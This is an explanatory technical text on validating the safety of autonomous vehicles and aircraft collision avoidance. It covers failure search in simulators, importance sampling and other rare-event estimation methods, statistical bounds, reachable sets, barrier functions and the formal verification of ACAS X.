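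Unavoidable crashes can still be worth keeping, because the software also chose the speed and position that a test of the last few seconds takes as given. At 20 m/s, the braking car cannot avoid an obstacle 35 metres away, however promptly it brakes, but at 18 m/s it would stop in time. A designer looking for errors in emergency braking can reasonably filter out this crash, but someone reviewing how fast the car should drive needs to see it. An approver does too, because it counts towards the total failure rate whoever is to blame.

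### Starting in a cheap simulator

Even an efficient search may need tens of thousands of simulator steps. In *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021) reduce the computation by searching a simple simulator first and carrying the failure over to a detailed one.

They use the *backward algorithm*, which learns a hard task from a single example by starting near its end. Here, the example is a failing run from the simple simulator. The algorithm first starts the detailed simulator ten steps before the end of this run and trains a neural network to cause a failure from there. This is fairly easy because the car and the pedestrian are close together. Each time the network succeeds, the starting point moves back four steps, until the network can cause the failure from the beginning. The network doesn't have to copy the example,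 so it can adapt to differences between the simulators. If the starting point moves back five times in a row without a failure, the algorithm rejects the example as a product of the simple simulator's inaccuracy.

Koren and colleagues tested four kinds of difference between the simulators, using the crosswalk again:

| What the simple simulator lacked | Simple steps | Detailed steps, backward algorithm | Detailed steps, direct search |
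|---|---|---|---|
| Short time steps | 25,600 | 15,230 | 44,800 |
| Precise positions and speeds | 57,200 | 2,840 | 46,800 |
| Software that smooths noisy measurements | 112,000 | 2,750 | 44,800 |
| A lidar-based perception system | 100,000 | 6,330 | 135,000 |

In the first three rows, the backward algorithm began with the network from the simple simulator. This usually made it faster, but in other trials it found nothing until the team restarted with an untrained network. The savings of up to 95% that Koren and colleagues report don't count the steps run in the simple simulator. In the third row, the method saves computing time only if a simple step takes less than about three-eighths as long as a detailed one, which is a modest requirement for real simulators. On NVIDIA's DriveSim, which generates images for the perception software, the method found a failure in 4,060 steps, which took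 ten hours. At that speed, a direct search of 44,800 steps would take four and a half days.

All these tests used the same simple driving program, which ignores pedestrians outside the road. Commercial software may have failures that are much harder to transfer. The method also biases the search towards failures that exist in both simulators, so it can miss those that occur only in the detailed one. Koren and colleagues accept this because they want an instructive failure, but they warn that the same bias could lead to a serious underestimate of the total failure probability.

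### When the search finds nothing

In 82 of the 100 two-aircraft situations, the search of ACAS X found no near mid-air collision (NMAC). Lee and colleagues could not tell whether an NMAC was impossible from those starting positions or the algorithm had missed one. In theory, their tree search converges on the best run as the number of rounds grows without limit, but they stopped after 2,000 rounds. Searches with neural networks can also stop improving at a mediocre solution.

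The 3/n bound does not apply to 2,000 runs aimed at causing a failure, because it requires independent runs drawn from the disturbance model. A search that gets stuck may produce 2,000 slight variations on the same harmless encounter.

Testers can try to measure how much of the model a search has covered. One measure in the survey by Corso and colleagues is *dispersion*, the radius of the largest region of the disturbance space that contains no test. It is of little use for long encounters because a few thousand runs cover almost none of the possible sequences of disturbances. Testers can instead track the states the runs have reached and stop when further runs add few new ones. This is more practical, but a search may also stop reaching new states because it is stuck.

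Testing the search on known failures gives better evidence. The three-aircraft search found a coordination fault that the developers already knew about, which suggests that it can find real faults of that kind. A tester can also plant faults, for example by making the braking software ignore one reading in five. If the search finds nine out of ten planted faults and then finds nothing in the original software, the software probably has few faults that are as easy to reach. It may still have faults that take a longer or rarer chain of disturbances to trigger, and the search gives no estimate of how often those would cause a crash.

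## Estimate how often the system fails

A search can find the braking car's likeliest collision, but an approver also needs to know how often the car will collide. The simplest way to find out is *Monte Carlo simulation*. The tester draws disturbances at random from the disturbance model, runs the simulator n times, and divides the number of failures by n. On average this gives the right answer, whatever the system and however many disturbances it faces. The typical size of the error, called the *standard error*, is

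standard error = √( P(1 − P) / n )

where P is the true failure probability. Dividing by P gives the relative error, which for rare failures is close to 1/√(nP). Since nP is the expected number of failures, precision depends only on how many failures the tester sees. A hundred failures give a relative error of 10%, and an error of 1% takes ten thousand.

The braking car fails 9.1 times in a million approaches, so a tester needs about 11 million runs to see a hundred failures. At a minute per run, one processor would take 21 years. With only 10,000 runs, the estimate is zero about nine times in ten, and otherwise it is at least 100 in a million, eleven times too high. Moss (2021) warns in *Algorithms for Efficient Validation of Black-Box Systems* that random search may severely underestimate a rare failure probability or put it at zero.

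### Sample where the failures are

*Importance sampling* draws dangerous disturbances more often than they really occur and then corrects for having done so. Let p(x) be the disturbance model and q(x) the distribution the tester draws from instead, called the *proposal*. Multiplying and dividing by q leaves the failure probability unchanged:

P = ∫ 1{x fails} p(x) dx = ∫ 1{x fails} × [p(x)/q(x)] × q(x) dx

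The second integral is an average over draws from q, so the tester can estimate it by running n simulations with disturbances drawn from q, adding up the weights w = p(x)/q(x) of the failing runs, and dividing by n.

For the braking car, a sensible proposal is a normal distribution centred on the failure boundary at 38.6 metres, with the same standard deviation of 5 metres. About half the runs then fail. A failure at the boundary has a weight of about 1/9,700, because the proposal produces that distance 9,700 times as often as the disturbance model does. A failure at 35 metres has a weight of 1/208,000.

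The spread of these weights determines how many runs the tester needs. If the boundary lies z standard deviations from the original mean, the average squared weight, counting safe runs as zero, is

E[w²] = exp(z²) × Φ(−2z)

where Φ(−2z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below −2z. With z = 4.29, this is 5.84 times P². The variance of one run is then 4.84 P², and a relative error of 10% takes 4.84/0.01 = 484 runs. About 500 runs do the work of 11 million.

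The best possible proposal is the *failure distribution*, which is the disturbance model restricted to the runs that fail. Every run drawn from it would fail and have a weight of exactly P, so a single run would be enough to find P. We can't use it directly because writing down its density requires knowing P, so many methods approximate it instead.

A proposal that produces more failures isn't necessarily better. If the tester centres the draws on 20 metres, nearly every run ends in a collision, but most of these collisions are so unlikely that they contribute almost nothing to P. The collisions that contribute most, just below 38.6 metres, come up only about once in 10,000 runs. The tester would need about 400,000 runs for a 10% error, and an estimate from 500 runs would probably be less than a fifth of the true value.

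### A small error bar on a wrong answer

Suppose the car has a second fault. Its perception software mistakes any object first detected more than 80 metres away for a false reflection and ignores it from then on. Detection beyond 80 metres happens 32 times in a million, so the true failure probability is 41 in a million.

A tester who knows only about late detections centres the proposal distribution on 38.6 metres, runs 500 simulations, and reports a failure probability of 9 in a million, with a standard error of about 1 in a million. The chance that any one of those runs has a detection distance above 80 metres is less than 1 in 10 quadrillion. The standard error is calculated from the spread of the weights in the sample, so it doesn't account for the second fault, which none of the runs contains.

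The estimate is still mathematically unbiased. A run beyond 80 metres would have a weight of about 270 billion, enough to correct the average over an extremely large number of repeated studies, but this doesn't help someone who runs only one. Running 5,000 simulations instead of 500 would shrink the reported error, but the estimate would be just as wrong.

*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) shows a similar problem with real test software. It compares several ways of sampling sensor noise that leads to collisions. In one scenario, the cross-entropy method produced too few failures in two outlying regions and far too many of a relatively rare kind. The comparison was possible because plain Monte Carlo had already found the true pattern of failures. When failures are rarer, testers don't have that reference.

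### Approach the failure region in stages

For most systems nobody knows where the failure boundary lies, so the tester has to find a proposal by running the simulator. The *cross-entropy method* starts with a family of distributions, such as normal distributions with different means, and improves the choice in rounds:

1. Draw a batch of disturbances from the current proposal and simulate them.
2. Rank the runs by robustness and keep the worst, typically between 1% and 20% of them according to Corso and colleagues.
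3. Give each of these runs its weight p/q and fit a new proposal to them. For a normal distribution with a fixed spread, the new mean is the weighted average, Σwx/Σw.
4. Repeat until enough of the runs are real failures, then use the final proposal for the estimate.

With the standard deviation fixed at 5 metres and the worst 10% kept, the braking car needs three rounds. These are the values a large batch would give:

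| Round | Centre of the draws | Runs kept | New centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 m | Detection below 53.6 m | 51.2 m |
| 2 | 51.2 m | Detection below 44.8 m | 43.4 m |
| 3 | 43.4 m | Real failures, below 38.6 m | 37.5 m |

Three rounds of 1,000 runs, plus 500 for the final estimate, make 3,500 runs in total. For many common families of distributions, the fitting step is a simple formula. Researchers have used the method on both aircraft collision avoidance and driving software. Its weakness is that it depends on the family chosen. For example, one normal distribution can't cover two separate failure regions without also covering everything between them. A mixture of several normals avoids this problem, but the tester has to guess how many to use.

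*Subset simulation*, which the survey by Corso and colleagues calls multilevel splitting, needs no family. It breaks one rare event into a chain of common ones:

P(fail) = P(level 1) × P(level 2 | level 1) × … × P(fail | last level)

The tester starts with ordinary Monte Carlo runs, keeps the 10% with the lowest robustness, and replaces the rest with copies of these. The algorithm then varies each copy using a random walk called *Markov chain Monte Carlo*. At each step, it slightly changes the copy's disturbances and accepts or rejects the change based on the disturbance model, always rejecting changes that raise robustness above the level. Once the copies have spread out enough to represent all runs below the level, the tester can again keep the worst 10%.

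For the braking car, the levels are detection distances of 53.6, 48.4, 44.5, 41.4 and 38.7 metres. Of the runs below the last level, 91% are failures, so the estimated failure probability is 0.1⁵ × 0.91 = 9.1 in a million. A relative error of 10% requires at least 27,000 runs, and more in practice because runs that descend from the same copy resemble each other. That is far more than the cross-entropy method needs here, but the surviving runs can form any shape, including several separate clusters.

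Both methods use robustness to guide their search. For a car that ignores objects first detected beyond 80 metres, a detection at 79 metres looks extremely safe, since the car stops 40 metres short. Both methods therefore move towards shorter distances and away from this second fault. The first thousand random runs have a 3% chance of triggering it.

### Replace the simulator with a cheap copy

If each simulation takes a lot of computing, a tester can use a few of them to fit a *surrogate*, a fast approximation that predicts which disturbances cause a failure. In the braking example, a tester who knows that the car stops after detecting an obstacle at 60 metres and crashes after detecting one at 20 can try 40 metres, then keep halving the interval that contains the boundary between stopping and crashing. After 12 runs, the tester knows the boundary to within a centimetre and can use the disturbance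 model to calculate the failure probability to within 1%, without any more simulations.

Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, extend this idea to systems with irregular or separate failure regions. Their surrogate is a *Gaussian process*, which predicts a failure probability for each untested input, along with an uncertainty that grows with the distance from the inputs already tested. Each round adds three real tests:

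1. One goes where the surrogate is most uncertain, with a preference for likely inputs. That preference fades from round to round, so the search eventually covers unlikely inputs too.
2. One goes to the predicted failure boundary, where the surrogate's failure probability is near 50%.
3. One is a random draw from the predicted failure region, in proportion to how likely each input is.

After the tests, the program evaluates the surrogate on a fine grid of inputs and divides the probability of the predicted failures by the total probability.

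The first kind of test is the best protection against a missed region. In the braking example, it would eventually try a detection distance of 90 metres because no earlier run had. The method also needs only a pass or a fail from each run, so it suits perception software, which either detects a runway or doesn't. The cross-entropy method and subset simulation need a margin to rank runs by.

The main test case was a neural network that detects the runway in camera images during the approach. Moss and colleagues, two of whom worked at the aircraft company Xwing, varied the glide slope angle and the distance to the runway in a flight simulator and counted each missed runway as a failure. According to their paper, the method was already supplementing the FAA certification process for an autonomous cargo aircraft. On test problems with known answers, it was more accurate than Monte Carlo with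 orders of magnitude fewer runs. In one of these problems, Monte Carlo produced no estimate after 252,500 runs.

The runway study used a 500 × 500 grid over only two inputs. A grid that fine over ten inputs would have about 10²⁷ points. The time to fit a Gaussian process also grows with the cube of the number of tests, so the surrogate becomes slow to fit when a complicated boundary requires many tests. Once the real tests stop, the estimate describes the surrogate rather than the system. If the surrogate has missed a small, isolated region of failures, evaluating it at more points will not reveal them.

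### Why many disturbances are harder than few

Plain Monte Carlo is indifferent to the number of disturbances, but importance sampling is not. The weight of a run is the product of one factor for every disturbance, so small mismatches multiply. Suppose a proposal shifts each of d independent normal disturbances by δ standard deviations more than it needs to. The excess spread in the weights then divides the effective number of runs by

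exp(dδ²)

Shifting one disturbance by a tenth of a standard deviation reduces the number of useful runs by 1%, but shifting 1,200 disturbances by the same amount divides it by about 160,000. A driving scenario can easily have that many disturbances, because every sensor reading at every time step is a separate one. A search policy that adds needless noise throughout a run, as adaptive stress testing often does, can therefore be useless as a proposal distribution for estimating the failure rate, even if it is good at causing crashes.

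Subset simulation avoids these products. Corso and colleagues say it scales better to large problems than methods with an explicit proposal, but Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024) say in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* that random walks like the ones it uses still struggle in high dimensions. The two judgements are compatible. A random walk has to take small steps to stay below its level, and with hundreds of disturbances it may need many steps to get from one kind of failure to another.

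Engineers in industry report the same limit. In *From Research to Practice* (Song, Nouri and colleagues, 2026), 21 practitioners at a large car company reviewed 17 papers on testing driving software, chosen from 1,389 search results, and were asked whether each could work for them. The method in one paper learns a distribution of traffic situations from recorded car-following data, then uses subset simulation to estimate how often the software fails. The practitioners said they already use similar techniques, but named high-dimensional scenario spaces as a key limitation. More generally, they complained that even simple scenarios have many parameters, and that papers often don't make clear which ones a method varies.

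One of the more basic obstacles was that many of the company's scenarios were recordings that engineers could not freely modify, and none of the methods above work unless the tester can choose the disturbances. Of the 17 papers, 16 were about generating dangerous scenarios, and only one was about showing that testing is complete. This is one company's experience, and two of the study's authors work at Volvo Cars, but it suggests that researchers have studied how to find failures much more than how to decide when a system has been tested enough.

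### Choose each disturbance as the run unfolds

One way to handle long runs is to build the proposal one step at a time. Let P(s) be the probability of failure from state s onwards. If each disturbance x leads to one definite next state s′, Corso and colleagues give the ideal proposal as

q(x | s) = p(x | s) × P(s′) / P(s)

Each disturbance becomes more likely in proportion to how much it raises the risk of failure. The weight of a step from state s to state s′ is P(s)/P(s′), where P is the probability of failure from a given state. Multiplying the weights of all the steps cancels every term except the first numerator and the last denominator. The last denominator is 1 because the run has failed, so the total weight is the failure probability from the starting state.

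For example, a car might crash only if its sensor misses eleven readings in a row, with a 10% chance of each miss. The ideal proposal distribution makes every reading a miss. Each step then has a weight of 0.1, so a single run gives the exact crash probability, 0.1¹¹ or 1 in 100 billion.

The function P(s) obeys a backward equation like the one behind the ACAS X table. For traffic, this equation is much too large to solve exactly, so testers use reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning works poorly here because in almost every second of driving, nothing the other road users do could cause a crash. Random variation from all these seconds obscures what could be learned from the few informative ones. In *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) call this the "curse of rarity" and note that safe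 examples can outnumber failures by more than a million to one.

Feng and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023). They remove states that are not safety-critical from the training data and join the critical ones together, so that a neural network learns only from moments when another vehicle's manoeuvre could affect safety. The trained network then controls the surrounding traffic and makes dangerous manoeuvres more frequent at those moments.

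Cutting most of the data out of the training set affects only the choice of proposal. During a test, the simulator still runs through every moment. In uncritical moments, the other vehicles behave as they do in the model of natural traffic, and the weight of the step is 1. In critical moments, the network changes how they behave, and the weight corrects for the change. A badly trained network makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it, provided the network never gives zero probability to a manoeuvre that could lead to a crash.

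Feng and colleagues reported that this made evaluation between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster. They also drove a real automated vehicle on test tracks among simulated traffic. The speed-up is relative to testing in the natural traffic model, so the estimated crash rate is only as accurate as that model.

A developer has to train the network against some driving program, usually a stand-in, and the vehicle under test may fail in different situations. Later work has concentrated on this problem. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) applies dense reinforcement learning to test environments that adapt. Yang, Shuo Feng and colleagues start with a neural network that predicts the stand-in's failures and correct it with results from the real system. If they can run many tests, they retrain the network as they go. Otherwise, they only adjust the weights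 in a mixture of simpler models. They report that this finds failures more efficiently than using a fixed stand-in.

As a precaution, Yang and colleagues draw a fixed share ε of their tests from natural traffic and the rest from situations the network predicts to be dangerous. They point out that this covers every failure with probability one, which is true if testing never ends. With ε = 10%, a fault the network misses turns up at a tenth of its natural rate. The braking car's second fault would then appear once in about 316,000 runs, ten times as many as plain Monte Carlo would need.

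### Learn to generate failures

A *diffusion model* is a neural network of the kind that generates images. During training, a program takes an example and adds a little random noise to it, over and over, until nothing but noise remains:

xₖ = √(1 − βₖ) × xₖ₋₁ + √βₖ × (fresh noise)

The network learns to reverse these steps, so it can start from pure noise and produce a new example that resembles the training data. Delecki and colleagues train such a network on sequences of disturbances, with the robustness of each run as an extra input. A tester can then use it to generate disturbances for a chosen robustness, such as a value below zero.

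Their method, *diffusion-based failure sampling*, starts with no failures to learn from, so it approaches them in stages, as the cross-entropy method does. It trains the network on ordinary runs and finds the robustness level that the worst half of them fall below. It then uses the network to generate runs anywhere between that level and failure, simulates them, measures their true robustness, and retrains on all the runs so far that are below the level. The level drops with each round until it reaches failure.

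Diffusion models are flexible enough to represent many separate kinds of failure in very long sequences. The largest test, an automatic system that keeps an F-16 from hitting the ground, had six noisy measurements at each of 200 time steps, or 1,200 disturbances. For comparison, Delecki and colleagues first found the true failures by brute force. This took 2 billion runs and 520 days of computing for a simulated lunar lander that failed 5.6 times in 10 million runs. The diffusion model was limited to 100,000 runs. Across five test problems, it reproduced the range of failures better than either the cross-entropy method or adaptive stress testing.

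However, the diffusion model does not directly estimate how often failures happen. That requires a weight for each run, which depends on the density q(x) with which the network generates the run. This density is much harder to obtain from a diffusion model than from a normal distribution. The published algorithm also trains on its own earlier output without reweighting it, so the mix of failures it generates only approximates the true mix. In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, up to 21% of generated noise sequences led to a collision. This percentage measures how efficiently the network produces collisions and depends on the network as much as on the car.

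### Two thousand clean runs and 284 crashes

Warner and colleagues ran three of these methods on the same commercial trucking software, in the cut-in scenario with sensor noise. They first compared the software with a simple textbook driver model. Under random noise, the textbook model collided in 40.1% of runs and the commercial software in none.

They then trained adaptive stress testing and diffusion-based failure sampling for 1,000 runs each and evaluated the results:

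| | Monte Carlo | Adaptive stress testing | Diffusion sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation runs | 2,000 | 300 | 300 |
| Runs with a collision | 0% | 94.6% | 3.1% |
| Average log-likelihood of the noise | no collisions | −2,870 | −1,491 |
| Average squared speed of impact | no collisions | 165 | 115 |
| Computing time | 26 h 14 min | 5 h 32 min | 3 h 53 min |
| Computing cost per collision | no collisions | $0.023 | $0.518 |

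The diffusion model's collision rate was 3.0% (nine collisions in 300 runs), not the 3.1% in the published table. If the speeds are in metres per second, the average impact speed was roughly 11 to 13 m/s.

Adaptive stress testing needed much less computation to find a collision, but its collisions resembled each other and came from far less plausible noise. The difference of 1,380 in log-likelihood means that a typical noise sequence from the diffusion model had a density about 10⁶⁰⁰ times as high. Part of the gap may come from differences in how long the runs lasted. Even so, Warner and colleagues found the diffusion model's failures about as likely as ordinary random noise, so the diffusion model is better for an engineer who wants to know which failures might really happen.

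The 2,000 random Monte Carlo runs could all miss these collisions even if the noise in them was as likely as ordinary noise, because that likelihood refers to one exact sequence of noise, and safe sequences vastly outnumber dangerous ones. Similarly, only about one in a million sequences of 1,000 coin tosses begins with twenty heads, even though every exact sequence is equally likely.

Four of the nine diffusion-sampled collisions were unavoidable by the study's definition, because the truck would have had to brake harder than its limit of 7 m/s². Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner, the part of the software that chooses the truck's path. Another ten runs were near misses, in which the vehicles came within 1.5 seconds of colliding. But the four collisions were unavoidable only in the last moments. On average, the required braking passed the limit 0.23 seconds before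 impact, while the 1.5-second warning came 2.24 seconds before impact. A planner that reacted to the warning might have avoided some of the four.

Like the 18% in the two-aircraft tests of ACAS X, the 94.6% and 3.1% measure how often the algorithms succeeded, not how often the truck fails. When Warner and colleagues tuned adaptive stress testing beforehand, its collision rate ranged from 3% to 100%, depending on settings such as the learning rate and batch size. The truck's own failure rate wouldn't depend on those settings. Despite having "importance sampling" in its title, the study doesn't weight the collisions to produce a failure probability.

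The observed 0% gives an upper bound on the failure rate, not the rate itself. The 2,000 runs were independent draws from the disturbance model with no collisions, so by the 3/n rule the collision probability is below 0.15% with 95% confidence. This bound applies to one cut-in scenario with noise set as an upper limit. It is also weak, because a truck that crashed in one of every 1,000 cut-ins would still have a 13.5% chance of completing 2,000 runs without a collision.

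More random runs would have strengthened the result for surprisingly little money. The 2,000 runs took about 47 seconds each on a machine that costs $1.20 an hour. At that rate, 3 million runs would cost about $47,000, not counting software licences. If none ended in a collision, the bound would fall to 1 in a million. A trucking company could afford that for one scenario, but not for thousands of scenarios, repeated after every software update. At that scale, a good proposal distribution would pay for itself.

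### Guarantees from a limited number of runs

The 3/n rule holds for any number of runs, but the standard error of importance sampling carries no such promise, as the braking car's second fault showed. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive a bound that does. They mix the tester's proposal s(x) with the original disturbance model:

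q(x) = α s(x) + (1 − α) p(x)

No weight can then exceed W = 1/(1 − α), because q is never smaller than (1 − α)p. If half the runs come from each part, the largest possible weight is 2, compared with 270 billion in the earlier example. With N independent runs, the following holds with confidence 1 − β:

P(fail) ≤ Z + √( 2V ln(2/β) / N ) + 7W ln(2/β) / (3(N − 1))

Here Z is the average weighted result and V is its sample variance. A good proposal makes V small, and the bound then tightens roughly in proportion to 1/N instead of 1/√N.

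Dietrich and colleagues tested this on a quadrotor drone that has to stay within a range of heights. Its true failure probability was about 1.37%. After a million runs, their method gave an upper bound of 1.38%, while the standard bound for plain Monte Carlo was 1.43%. In a second test, with a car braking behind another, the true failure probability was 0.845% and the new bound again converged faster than the standard one. Both systems failed often enough that importance sampling wasn't needed.

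For rare failures, the last term of the formula dominates. When half of the braking car's runs are centred on the failure boundary, that term is about 17/N at 95% confidence. Showing that the car fails less than once in 100,000 approaches would then take around 20 million runs, or about 11.5 million if only a tenth are centred there. Plain Monte Carlo would need 70 million. A guarantee therefore takes far more runs than the 500 that were enough for an estimate with a 10% error.

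The guarantee needs so many more runs because it has to allow for failures that the proposal misses. Only runs drawn from the original disturbance model can limit how likely those failures could be, and these runs find rare failures no faster than direct simulation does. They still offer protection, because among 20 million runs, half of them drawn from the original model, the second fault beyond 80 metres would appear more than 300 times.

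The bound also holds only under conditions that are easy to break. The tester must be able to calculate both densities, which rules out most diffusion models and any simulator that doesn't provide the probability density of its disturbances. The runs must be independent, so the output of a random walk doesn't qualify. The tester must also fix the proposal before drawing the runs used to compute the bound. Adjusting the proposal until the bound looks good, or reusing the runs that trained it, invalidates the stated confidence level. P(fail) is still the failure probability under the disturbance model, so a correctly computed bound may not hold for the real system if that model understates the danger.

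## Prove safety within stated limits and enforce it in operation

Sampling can show that the braking car fails less than once in 100,000 approaches, but only after millions of runs. A proof can show that it never fails as long as every disturbance stays within stated bounds, such as detection from at least 38.6 metres and brakes that deliver at least 7 m/s². The proof covers every approach within those bounds, including ones that sampling would miss, but not approaches with weaker brakes or later detection.

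A proof also limits the failure probability. If the system can't fail while its disturbances x stay inside a bound B, then

P(fail) ≤ P(x falls outside B)

For detection distance alone, this gives the same 9 in a million as before. If the brakes are also weaker than 7 m/s² in one approach in 1,000, the limit rises to about 1,009 in a million, even though most approaches with weak brakes would end safely. Someone still has to measure how often each assumption fails, and in a good system those failures are also rare.

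Proofs are also hard to find for large systems. Lee and colleagues note that engineers often have to simplify the model or analyse only part of the system. They add that when a theorem prover fails to find a proof, the system's safety remains uncertain.

### Sets of safe states

A *reachable set* contains every state that a system can get into from given starting states under given bounds on the disturbances. A program can calculate it one step at a time:

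Xₜ₊₁ = { next(s, x) for every s in Xₜ and every x within the bounds }

Here next(s, x) is the state one step after s under disturbance x, including the effect of the system's own action. The system is safe for T steps if none of the sets from X₀ to X_T contains a failure.

Suppose the car detects an obstacle between 45 and 50 metres away and brakes at between 6 and 7 m/s². It stops between 1.7 and 11.4 metres short of the obstacle, so it is safe. If the brakes might deliver only 5 m/s², the set of possible stopping positions extends 5 metres past the obstacle and the proof fails.

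Exact reachable sets often have complicated shapes, so programs enclose them in larger, simpler ones such as boxes. If the larger set contains no failure, neither does the true set, but the larger set may contain a failure that can't happen. For example, a car that always swerves two metres to the left or right of an obstacle never hits it, but an interval that covers both paths also covers the obstacle. These errors build up because each step starts from the previous step's enlarged set. Working backwards from the failures to all the states that could lead to them sometimes gives a tighter answer.

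A proof for T steps gives no guarantee about the next one. An *invariant set* S does, because the system can always stay inside it:

for every s in S, some action a keeps next(s, a, x) in S for every x within the bounds

If S contains no failures and the system starts in S and takes these actions, it never fails, however long it runs. For the braking car, S contains every state in which the gap at the moment of detection is at least

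0.5v + v²/(2b)

where v is the speed and b is the weakest braking the proof allows. (As the half-second reaction time runs out, the time remaining replaces the 0.5.) At 20 m/s, the gap must be at least 38.6 metres for b = 7 m/s² and 50 metres for b = 5, a reasonable figure for a wet road. A car that detects an obstacle at 45 metres is inside the dry-road set but outside the wet-road one. If the road is wet, it hits the obstacle at about 7 m/s. The dry-road proof contains no error, but its assumption about the brakes is false.

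A *barrier function* h turns an invariant set into a condition that is easier to check. It must be negative in every failure state, and wherever h = 0 its rate of change must be zero or positive. A system that starts with h ≥ 0 then can't cross into the negative region. For the braking car, with r for the reaction time remaining, a suitable function is

h = d − vr − v²/(2b)

where d is the gap. During the reaction time, d and vr shrink at the same rate, so h stays constant. Once the car brakes at an actual deceleration of a, the rate of change of h is v(a/b − 1). This is never negative if the brakes deliver at least b. If the proof assumes 7 m/s² and the wet road allows only 5, h falls by 5.7 metres per second at first and by 11.4 metres over the whole stop, which is the difference between 50 and 38.6.

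Dietrich and colleagues built such an error into their car-following test. They took a set of starting states that is safe for a car braking at 8 m/s², then limited the car's braking to 3 m/s². The failures lay near the edge of the set, and the failure rate of 0.845% depends on how many states have large gaps. At 20 m/s, our braking car would need 76.7 metres to stop at 3 m/s², compared with 35 metres at 8 m/s², so it would crash after every detection between those distances.

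Finding a barrier function for a complicated system is difficult. A neural network can learn a candidate, but someone then has to prove that the condition holds at every point. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, report that some work on learned barriers skips this proof. They also found that verification of continuous-time controllers had not scaled beyond simple linear ones.

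### Safety as a game against the disturbances

*Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* calculates the safe set for systems that have no simple braking formula. It treats safety as a game in which the controller tries to keep the system away from failure and the disturbances do their worst. Let g(s) be the margin in state s, such as the gap to the obstacle. The smallest margin that the controller can guarantee over the next k steps is V_k(s), where V₀(s) = g(s) and

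V_{k+1}(s) = min( g(s), max over a of min over x of V_k(next(s, a, x)) )

The safe states are those where V stays at or above zero however many steps the calculation covers. This resembles the backward calculation behind the ACAS X table, but with the worst next state in place of the average one, and the smallest margin in place of the total reward. As the time steps shrink, the formula becomes a partial differential equation,

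∂V/∂τ = min( 0, max over a of min over x of ∇V · f(s, a, x) )

where τ is the length of time the guarantee covers and f gives the rate of change of the state.

The analysis doesn't use probabilities, so a gust of wind that occurs once in a trillion flights counts as much as calm air if it is inside the bounds. This makes the bounds difficult to choose. If they allow an oncoming car to swerve at any moment, no state on a two-lane road is safe and the analysis can't help anyone choose between driving programs. Tighter bounds give a larger safe set but leave out events that could happen.

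The standard calculation stores V on a grid, which outgrows a computer's memory as quickly as the exact table for an MDP. With 100 values for each variable, a grid for the braking car's gap and speed has 10,000 points. Adding the gap and speed of a car behind, and the first car's heading and position across the road, brings this to a trillion points, or four terabytes at four bytes per point. The method is therefore practical for a few variables but not for the many in a busy junction.

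### What theorem provers showed about ACAS X

A theorem prover can avoid the grid by working with formulas that cover all states at once. The ACAS X table was an unusually hard case because it came from an optimiser, not from rules that someone could check one by one. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) analysed a prototype for the FAA. They worked out the states in which each advisory is safe, proved the result correct, and compared it with the table. They could not prove that the system always prevents a near mid-air collision (NMAC), because two aircraft may start too close for any advisory to help.

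The model has two aircraft. The other aircraft flies in a straight line at constant speed, and the system's own aircraft changes only its vertical speed. The system has the exact positions and speeds of both aircraft. After a limited delay, the pilot accelerates towards the advised vertical speed at no less than a quarter of gravitational acceleration (g/4).

For an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, the slowest response these rules allow is to accelerate upward at g/4 and then climb steadily. Every other compliant response stays on or above the resulting path. The advisory is therefore safe if, at every moment, the other aircraft is more than 500 feet from that path horizontally or more than 100 feet below it.

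The assumed delay strongly affects the result. For two aircraft in level flight at the same altitude, a pilot who responds at once gains 100 feet in 5.6 seconds, and one who first flies level for three seconds takes 8.6 seconds. But the proof also covers pilots who accelerate at up to g/3 in either direction during the delay. A pilot who dives for those three seconds needs 17 seconds in total to get 100 feet above the starting altitude. Covering this case makes the guarantee stronger, but it also rules out advisories that would work for nearly all pilots.

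Jeannin and colleagues wrote the model in *differential dynamic logic*, which combines program steps with differential equations. Their theorem has the form

p → [α] q

which means that every run of program α from a state satisfying p ends in a state satisfying q. Here p requires the aircraft to start in a safe region, and q is the absence of an NMAC. In each cycle of α, the system keeps its advisory or chooses another that passes the safe-region test, the pilot chooses any compliant acceleration, and both aircraft fly on for any length of time. The cycle can repeat without limit, so the safe region works as an invariant set.

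The team described the region in two equivalent forms. One refers to every future moment and is easier to use in a proof. The other consists of explicit inequalities, which a computer can check quickly against the table. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) uses the same theorem as an example of how to carry a proof from one form to the other.

The table has seven dimensions and about 648 billion entries. With a three-second delay, Jeannin and colleagues found 15.2 billion counterexamples, or 2.3%, in which the table's advisory failed the test and another advisory would have passed. The other 97.7% includes states where no advisory passed, so it is not a safety score. In the longer paper *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) restricted this test to about 196 billion entries with no advisory already in force. They again found around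 15 billion counterexamples, nearly 8% of the entries tested. Both percentages count every entry equally, however rarely it occurs in flight.

Most of these counterexamples are less serious than they look, because the test assumes that the pilot follows one advisory forever, whereas ACAS X often starts with a gentle advisory and strengthens it later. The 2016 paper added a weaker test, which an advisory passes if a later one can still prevent the NMAC. This left between 32 million and 899 million counterexamples (at most 0.14% of the table), depending on the assumed delays and accelerations.

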